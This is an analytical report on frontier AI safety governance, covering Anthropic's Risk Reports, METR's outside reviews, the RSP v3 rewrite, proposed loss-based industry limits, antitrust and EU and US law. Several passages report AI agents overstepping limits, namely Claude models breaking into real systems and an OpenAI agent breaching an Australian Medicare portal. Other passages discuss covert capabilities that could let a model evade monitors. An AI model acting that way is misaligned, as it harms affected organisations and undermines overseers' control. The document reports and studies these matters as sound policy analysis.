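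The report's contents list gives eight claims that fill in this sum, mostly in words such as "unlikely" and "low". The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. As evidence, Anthropic reports that in tests they were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. The next three cover the three groups of tendencies, and Anthropic bases them on experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, and its alignment audits. Two more say that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. The last two are that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, and that the risk of somebody deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

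Anthropic acknowledges that much of this depends on the first claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 percent chance of an unknown harmful tendency and that safeguards would miss 10 percent of the harm. The product is 0.1 percent. If the models have strong covert abilities, both figures rise, because the same skill that hides a tendency from testers also hides it from monitors. If the figures rise to 5 percent and 80 percent, the product is 4 percent, 40 times as much. Even a 10 percent chance that the first claim is wrong raises the average to about 0.5 percent (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 4), nearly five times the original estimate.

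Mowshowitz doubts the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from an unknown, widespread tendency. If the tendency is still unknown, he argues, Anthropic has already failed to detect it and probably hasn't contained it. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble, since it overlooked roughly 141,000 test runs with unintended internet access until OpenAI's incident prompted a search. Both objections seem to me good reasons to be less confident in those claims, though they don't show that the models are dangerous.

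Anthropic concludes that its argument points to a very low risk but rates the risk "low" to allow for uncertainty. The report also includes a review by Claude, which raises the concern that a company may train its models toward whatever it later measures. Elsewhere, Anthropic admits to several mistakes, including training on misaligned behavior during a production run and letting unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much information it could have withheld.

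The redactions mattered most in the section on automated research. Public readers learned only that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2, so they could not tell whether Anthropic was far below its threshold or, going by METR's figure of 1.97, almost at it. On the 9-fold baseline, a factor of 1.2 would mean a 14-fold gain in a year, compared with 76-fold for a factor of 1.97.

### When outside review is compulsory

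Anthropic has to commission a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the automated-research threshold, and if the report's redactions are so significant that a public reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, its board or the Trust can decide that the redactions are that significant. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any report, but according to Mowshowitz it did not do so for the August report.

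The next report is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, so the report could be the first to trigger a compulsory review.

Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous abilities can give misleading results, and their organization can't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. Neither the organization nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't have relatives, partners or housemates who work there. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer and needs the Trust's approval.

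The reviewers see the whole report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Different reviewers may take different sections. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They may publish any criticism, including of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information such as a model's size or cost.

The review's weak point is that it may come too late to affect the current decision. Reviewers can receive the report up to a week after the board does, when executives have already approved it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. A critical review can still embarrass the company or change its next decision. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier.

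The reviews of the August report were voluntary, and their terms differed from these rules:

| Review | What the reviewers got | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Full review under the policy | The whole report, less legally required redactions | Confidential information |
| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal report only | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR on automated research, November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | Any non-public information |

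Anthropic did not use its veto in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

### What METR's reviews found

Anthropic began practicing for these reviews in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from that summer's models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

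METR's sharpest disagreement concerned the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff that was too small and coarse to reveal much about overall risk, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

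METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone, which did not give readers good enough reasons to accept the conclusion. METR published a second version of its review to cover corrections it expected Anthropic to make, which suggests that outside criticism can improve a report even when the conclusion stays the same.

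In November, METR could state its main conclusions freely but could not publish most of the evidence, which Anthropic said could help other developers move faster. METR listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see what kinds are missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of the missing material.

### Is METR independent enough?

METR now works much more closely with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access", and that the company was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), puts the team at six people and says Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

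Anthropic's chief executive has compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees.

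Gyges is right about authority, since a bank supervisor has legal powers and METR can only publish. He is also right about numbers. When Anthropic searched its records for incidents like those in its cyber tests, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Six people reading one a minute, eight hours each working day, would need almost 13 years to read them all, so any reviewer has to rely on AI for most of the reading.

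METR has published serious criticism of Anthropic's reasoning, which makes the charge of dependence harder to sustain. Outside review has also led Anthropic to a case it had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic staff were assembling transcripts for METR when they found a set their own search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into a real system. METR seems useful as a well-informed critic, but it cannot replace a regulator.

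One way to depend less on a single company is to examine several at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### How government testing differs

Government institutes usually test the model, while a reviewer like METR also examines the company's argument. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tried to jailbreak Fable 5. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which an attacker could combine with another technique to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

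Testers and reviewers check different things, so a company that has had only one kind of check has left a large part of its decision unexamined. A tester can find a flaw that nobody at the company thought of, as the center did, but may never learn how the company weighed the result or what it decided about models it keeps in-house. Reviewers can catch a miscounted survey answer or a missing step in the argument, though they may have to trust the company's test results.

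### The record of compliance

In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported four lapses. Three were late testing, weak elicitation and a missing safety buffer. In the fourth, Anthropic had replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with others it thought better, without first updating the policy. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them, but it then loosened the rules on the testing interval and the buffer, so similar lapses in those areas would no longer break the policy.

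Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model without a model card, Google's term for a system card. Google told TechCrunch that it would publish one when the model became generally available, and put out a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Calling a model "experimental" is a weak excuse for delaying its card when the public can already use and misuse it.

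Other companies had similar gaps that year. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. Before the card came out, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

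In February 2026, according to Fortune, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk but not as a condition in its list of required safeguards, so the critics' reading was better.

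The incidents of 2026 also raised the question of how quickly and fully a company tells the people affected. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models. Representative Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote in September that Anthropic's answers to his questions were "insufficient". He complained that the company had not released the logs or said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized limits in the past year. A week later, Anthropic published its longer assessment, which covered a search of about 481 million transcripts, and said it had notified everyone affected.

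OpenAI's most serious delay involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

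The delay was a failure even if the agent did little damage, because a portal's operator can't fix the vulnerability, or check what else was done through it, until somebody reports the breach. How badly the delay reflects on OpenAI depends on when the company found out. If it didn't know for months, its monitoring was poor, and if it knew, it should have told the government at once. The Preparedness Framework sets no deadline for telling victims, although OpenAI (2026) covers incident response in a separate framework for its legal duties.

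### Protection for staff who speak up

Employees are often the only people who could know that a company has broken its policy. Anthropic lets them report a suspected breach anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate, protect the employee who reported it from retaliation and update the board every quarter. Since February 2026 staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who are unsure and don't want to accuse a colleague.

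OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework, and promises to track and investigate these concerns. Employees can also request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information.

Contracts can undo a company's promise to let staff raise safety concerns. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Anthropic's policy now prohibits any non-disparagement clause that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

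Staff also need enough information to recognize a problem. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now guarantees the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted version. Anthropic has a fair reason for the change, since leaks become more likely as a company grows. But it also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and there may now be fewer of them.

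## What a company does when competitors do not hold back

A company can follow its safety framework fully and still leave the public in danger, because a rival may have built a similar model without the safeguards. The careful company loses customers, staff and investment by delaying, while the total risk may hardly fall. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone might be safer if all the companies held back, but each has reason not to do so alone.

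### When stopping alone reduces the risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies share a market equally. Company A's model adds 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe. Company B takes less care, so its model adds 3 points with the same number of users. The effect of A withdrawing its model depends on where A's users go and how B responds.

| Illustrative example | Risk from A | Risk from B | Total |
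|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company stops | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A stops, and its users go without | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A stops, and 20 percent of its users move to B | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| A stops, and 80 percent of its users move to B | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| A stops, 80 percent move, and B adopts A's safeguards | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Suppose company A withdraws its model, and company B offers a rival model that is three times as dangerous per user. The withdrawal lowers the total risk only if fewer than a third of A's users switch to B. More generally, if a share s of users move to a rival that is k times as dangerous per user, withdrawing lowers the total risk when s × k is less than 1.

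Real attackers don't split evenly between A and B. Someone planning an attack would probably prefer B already, in which case A's withdrawal would barely raise or lower the risk. Stopping does the most good when A is the only company with a dangerous model, because it then removes all of the risk until B catches up. Stopping training also prevents A from losing control of the model it would have trained, whatever its rivals do.

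A company that sets an example hopes for the outcome in the last row of the table. Much of the argument over Anthropic's policy in 2026 was about how likely that outcome is.

### Clauses about other companies' models

All three main frameworks let a company consider marginal risk, but their requirements differ when it relies on a comparison with other companies' models.

| Framework | When other companies' models count | What the company must do |
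|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, adjustment clause | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Judge that looser safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to back this up |
| OpenAI, ordinary review | The Safety Advisory Group is judging whether safeguards are good enough | Consider the baseline risk from other companies' models |
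| Google | Google is judging a safety case or choosing a level of security | Consider what other public models offer and how well others protect similar models |
| Anthropic | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic defends going ahead partly by comparison with others | Explain the comparison, the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to warn the public and seek regulation; get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the comparison plays a major role |

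OpenAI added its adjustment clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) immediately reported that the clause had drawn criticism. According to the announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the clause applies when a rival releases a high-risk system. Under the framework itself, it also applies when a rival has developed such a system but not released it, which OpenAI would find much harder to confirm.

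The promise to stay more protective than the rival means little if the rival has almost no protection, even though the conditions look fairly strict. The word "meaningfully" is a bigger problem, because an increase in risk can be judged relative to the total. Suppose OpenAI's model adds 1 point of risk, and looser safeguards would make it 1.5. That extra half point raises the total by 12.5 percent if the rival's model adds 3 points, but by less than 2 percent if it adds 30. The smaller percentage is easier to dismiss, although the extra danger to the public is the same. Read this way, the clause gives OpenAI the most freedom to loosen its safeguards when the total risk is already highest.

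OpenAI may never need the adjustment clause, because its advisory group already considers baseline risk in every ordinary review. OpenAI doesn't require a separate announcement when a rival's model affects the result of one of these reviews.

Anthropic sets no minimum relative to its rivals, but it has to explain itself more fully. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the risk from other models. This makes it harder to present a dangerous model as safe just because a more dangerous one exists.

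### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its rule on marginal risk in February 2026, when it gave up a much stronger promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, recalls that the first version of the policy required the company to stop scaling, or to hold back new models, whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them.

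Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes how it grew. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

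Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic committed to maintaining its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies did. It turned the harder requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following them alone.

The two sets of measures differ most for a model that automates AI research. Acting alone, Anthropic plans to pursue the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which include complete logs of its critical development work. For the industry, it recommends the far more demanding standard that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require RAND's SL4 security. Anthropic also recommends that a developer restrict its insiders, including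 the chief executive.

Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not follow. Now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. An appendix sets out three situations in which competitors' conduct creates an obligation:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
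|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
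| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated research. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met that threshold, so the two promises to delay could already matter. Neither seems likely to apply, because the most plausible situation is several companies close together with uneven safeguards. OpenAI is too close for anyone to have clear evidence that Anthropic is alone. Strong evidence that every competitor is safe is just as unlikely, since one careless company would cancel that promise. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much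 longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might still pause in cases the appendix does not cover, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This addition, which Anthropic called a clarification, corrects the impression that the company had ruled out pausing on its own, but a promise to consider something gives outsiders little to check. In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in general releases, which is better evidence that the company will sometimes hold back when no rule requires it.

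### The reasons for the change

Anthropic started from the collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

The company had also expected that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the evidence would help Anthropic persuade governments and other developers to agree about the danger and act. The evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial showed that the risk was high. Governments, meanwhile, prioritized competitiveness and growth.

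The safeguards for later thresholds also seemed unachievable for a company acting alone. RAND had described SL5, its highest security level, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the safety levels it had not yet defined easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He considered the implied promise a design mistake and said he would have wanted it changed even though he did not think current models posed a high risk of catastrophe. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds could have forced a years-long pause, because he saw no other way to protect the weights from state attackers in time. That put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky did not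 think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Under the old policy, ASL-3 had got many teams to work together on resisting jailbreaks, which he attributed to the target being ambitious but achievable. The next targets were so far off that staff could only try ideas that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope. The new Roadmap of public goals was his attempt to set more targets like the ASL-3 one.

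Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore doesn't think the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all of them stopped and would agree to stop if they could trust one another. Because the evidence of danger would probably still be ambiguous when a company was due to pause, he expects that company to look alarmist and its competitors to find it easier to recruit and raise money. He thinks a unilateral pause might be right in some circumstances, but has very little confidence that anyone could specify them in advance.

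### Objections and replies

Williams and Freund expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. They doubt that a Risk Report in which the company admits an unacceptable risk but justifies deployment anyway would get the same reaction.

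Karnofsky's prediction and theirs are both guesses. The closest thing to a test is OpenAI's pause in 2026. It attracted a lot of attention, and the company remained among the leaders. But the pause lasted weeks and followed a public break-in, whereas Karnofsky was worried about a stop of several years with no such event to justify it. OpenAI's experience suggests that a short pause harms a company much less than his argument implies, but it is weak evidence about a long one.

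Mowshowitz worries that rivals' behavior will become a nearly universal excuse for going ahead. The old exception applied when another developer had already crossed a threshold, so that Anthropic would add only a little to the danger. The new policy lets Anthropic cross it first. A commenter on the forum LessWrong similarly argued that a careful developer stops being careful if it keeps up with a careless one by moving just as fast.

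In the two-company example, A's case for staying in the market depends on B being three times as dangerous per user. If competition raises A's risk from 1 point to 3, the two are equally dangerous, and A's withdrawal would reduce the total risk unless all its users moved to B. A company that says the world is safer with it in the market therefore has to keep showing that it is safer than its rivals. Anthropic's policy requires it to report on this comparison, but only if the company itself concludes that risk across the industry is high.

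Some critics objected that Anthropic treated the political climate as something it could not influence. Mowshowitz quotes I.M.J. McInnis, who argued on LessWrong that AI companies help create political will through what their leaders say in public, and that Anthropic's chief executive should say a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund likewise think that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should do more to bring it about. Defenders replied that publishing risk assessments and recommending rules for the industry is a way of pushing for regulation. That is partly true, but advocating regulation requires a much smaller sacrifice from a company than pausing, so Anthropic had less excuse for holding back on advocacy. By November its chief executive was publicly calling for companies to coordinate the pace of development.

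Williams and Freund also wanted more promises that Anthropic could keep on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying a model above a certain capability. These would have required little sacrifice, and the collective action problem is not a reason to reject them. Even so, Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite more favorably after studying it than when it appeared. As they saw it, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, as long as other companies did not copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

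### Was the promise ever unconditional?

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on what it had promised. When METR first described such policies in 2023, it suggested an exception for companies whose rivals raced ahead, and Anthropic had always been able to revise its own policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

Many people had understood the policy to be a firmer commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Mowshowitz also reproduces comments in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, scolded a critic for saying that the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear. Hubinger has since replied that he meant only that the text stated the conditions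 clearly, and that he never claimed Anthropic could not change them.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks the rewrite improved the policy, but that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgment, including his own, and said it deserved criticism. He also accepted that the policy had helped recruit people who cared about safety. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

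The promise therefore always had exceptions, both of which depended on another developer behaving dangerously. Anthropic invoked neither in February 2026 and instead removed the promise by rewriting the policy. It had the right to revise the policy, but if a company can delete a promise whenever keeping it looks unwise, the promise is closer to a statement of intent. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should now say "intending" instead of "committed".

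Hardly anyone in the dispute wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka himself called the old policy unworkable and thought a pause on those grounds would look like self-sabotage. He and Mowshowitz objected to the loss of trust, which also affects other companies. Competitors who doubt each other's promises have less reason to make any, and joint limits depend on such promises.

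### A shared limit measured by perplexity

In the two-company example, if B stops at the same point as A, A's users can't switch to a more dangerous model. A joint limit is attractive for this reason, and OpenAI proposed one in November 2026.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that companies should agree on evolving limits to how smart AI becomes relative to people, and should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman wanted limits even on perfectly aligned AI, because AI far beyond human understanding might also be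 beyond human control.

Their proposed yardstick came from an essay that Pachocki had published eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments of text. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and both fall as predictions improve.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, which is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a set milestone. This is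 an if-then commitment triggered by a number rather than by a description of what the model can do.

Anthropic had trouble deciding whether it had doubled the rate of progress, which shows the advantage of a numerical measure such as loss. Developers can forecast loss before a training run, when stopping is cheapest. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on training compute misses, as well as bigger computers. For this reason, a METR employee in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

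Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it leaves out whatever that stage adds. For example, Kaplan reports that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 respectively on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

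Under a limit on loss alone, both OpenAI models would have counted as equally advanced. A company could therefore stop just short of the limit in pretraining and keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path".

The companies' figures are also hard to compare, because each measures loss on its own private code. Repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code, so the same model could have a different loss at each company. Companies competing to build the best model want their loss to look low, but under a limit they would gain from making it look high, for example by testing on harder code. An outside body could supply a common secret test, but OpenAI's two essays include no outside checks.

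The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is too harsh on the idea but fair about its current state, because the companies have not agreed on a limit, the milestone that would let them pass it, or who would check. OpenAI's leaders deserve some credit for publishing data that helps competitors and for admitting that pausing work on their top models had come "at a real competitive cost".

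Loss would work better as one of several measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three others: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Computing figures that separated pretraining from reinforcement learning could reveal a company getting around a limit on loss. Anthropic plans to have its embedded outside evaluators monitor such figures. Altman and Pachocki go further in one respect by calling for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

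### The antitrust problem

Joint limits also create a legal risk, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Customers normally lose when competitors agree to hold back a better product, and a court might not accept safety as a justification.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported that month in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The claim may well fail, because publicly supporting a slowdown is different from agreeing to one. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing limits with competitors.

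Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies hold safety talks. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, because they suit different kinds of cooperation. Companies face less legal risk if they publish test results or adopt limits independently than if they negotiate a common date for stopping. Pachocki's plan, in which each company adopts the limits for itself, seems closer to the legally safer kind. It is also weaker, because a company without an agreement with its rivals has little assurance that they will stop too.

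Leading companies might abuse an antitrust waiver by using safety talks to protect their position against newcomers or to delay expensive improvements that customers want. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which information companies may share and which decisions they must still make separately. That guidance would probably be enough for work on common tests. A company deciding whether to halt a valuable training run would want firmer protection and some assurance about developers abroad, which a US waiver could not provide.

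## What the law requires

A law can hold rival companies to the same limit even if they would never agree to one among themselves. Since 2025 the European Union, California and New York have turned parts of the companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

California and New York require companies to publish and follow a framework. The EU also requires them to reduce risk, but lets each company propose its own definition of acceptable risk. A company breaches a duty to follow its framework by departing from what it wrote, even if no one is in danger. If a law sets a maximum level of risk, a company can follow its framework and still breach the law by releasing a model that exceeds that level.

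### From company policy to statute

Company frameworks served as a foundation for all three sets of rules, according to Williams and Freund. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, enacted in September 2025. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature described frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had adopted voluntarily, but added that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and those that didn't faced no penalty.

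Lawmakers weakened earlier versions of both state laws. Changes to California's SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' risk assessments of internal models confidential instead of public, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York cut its penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

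The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole article with one that has no such ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds the same pattern across the country, with the strictest bills failing and modest ones that mirror industry practice becoming law.

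### The EU's five steps

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure, and test them, including by attacking them.

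The Act itself gives little detail on how to do any of this. The EU's Code of Practice, from July 2025, fills in the detail, and its safety and security chapter takes a company through five steps:

1. Framework: The company describes how it will assess and reduce risk, sets tiers of risk, and lists the safeguards each tier calls for.
2. Risk analysis: It always examines four dangers, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also search for others through a structured process, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) summarizes.
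3. Acceptance decision: It compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk, and continues to develop, release or use the model only if the risk meets them.
4. Model Report: It sends the EU's AI Office its evidence and its reasons for going ahead.
5. Incident reports: It reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Both companies must still assess both dangers for the EU because they signed the Code, which has a fixed list of dangers to assess.

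The acceptance decision comes closest to a legal limit on risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), it governs development and use as well as release. A company could still set lenient criteria and meet them. But the EU AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk doesn't depend on those criteria, so the AI Office can object that they are too weak. SB 53 gives nobody in California a comparable power.

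Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among those the safety chapter covers, and xAI signed only that chapter. According to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, Microsoft also signed, while Meta declined. Meta must therefore show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties, which gives it more freedom over method but less certainty that regulators will be satisfied. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template, based mainly on the Code, for companies writing a framework from scratch.

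### The first months of EU enforcement

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a small team to check evidence from several companies that each release a new model every few months.

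The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but gives the date as 1 September.

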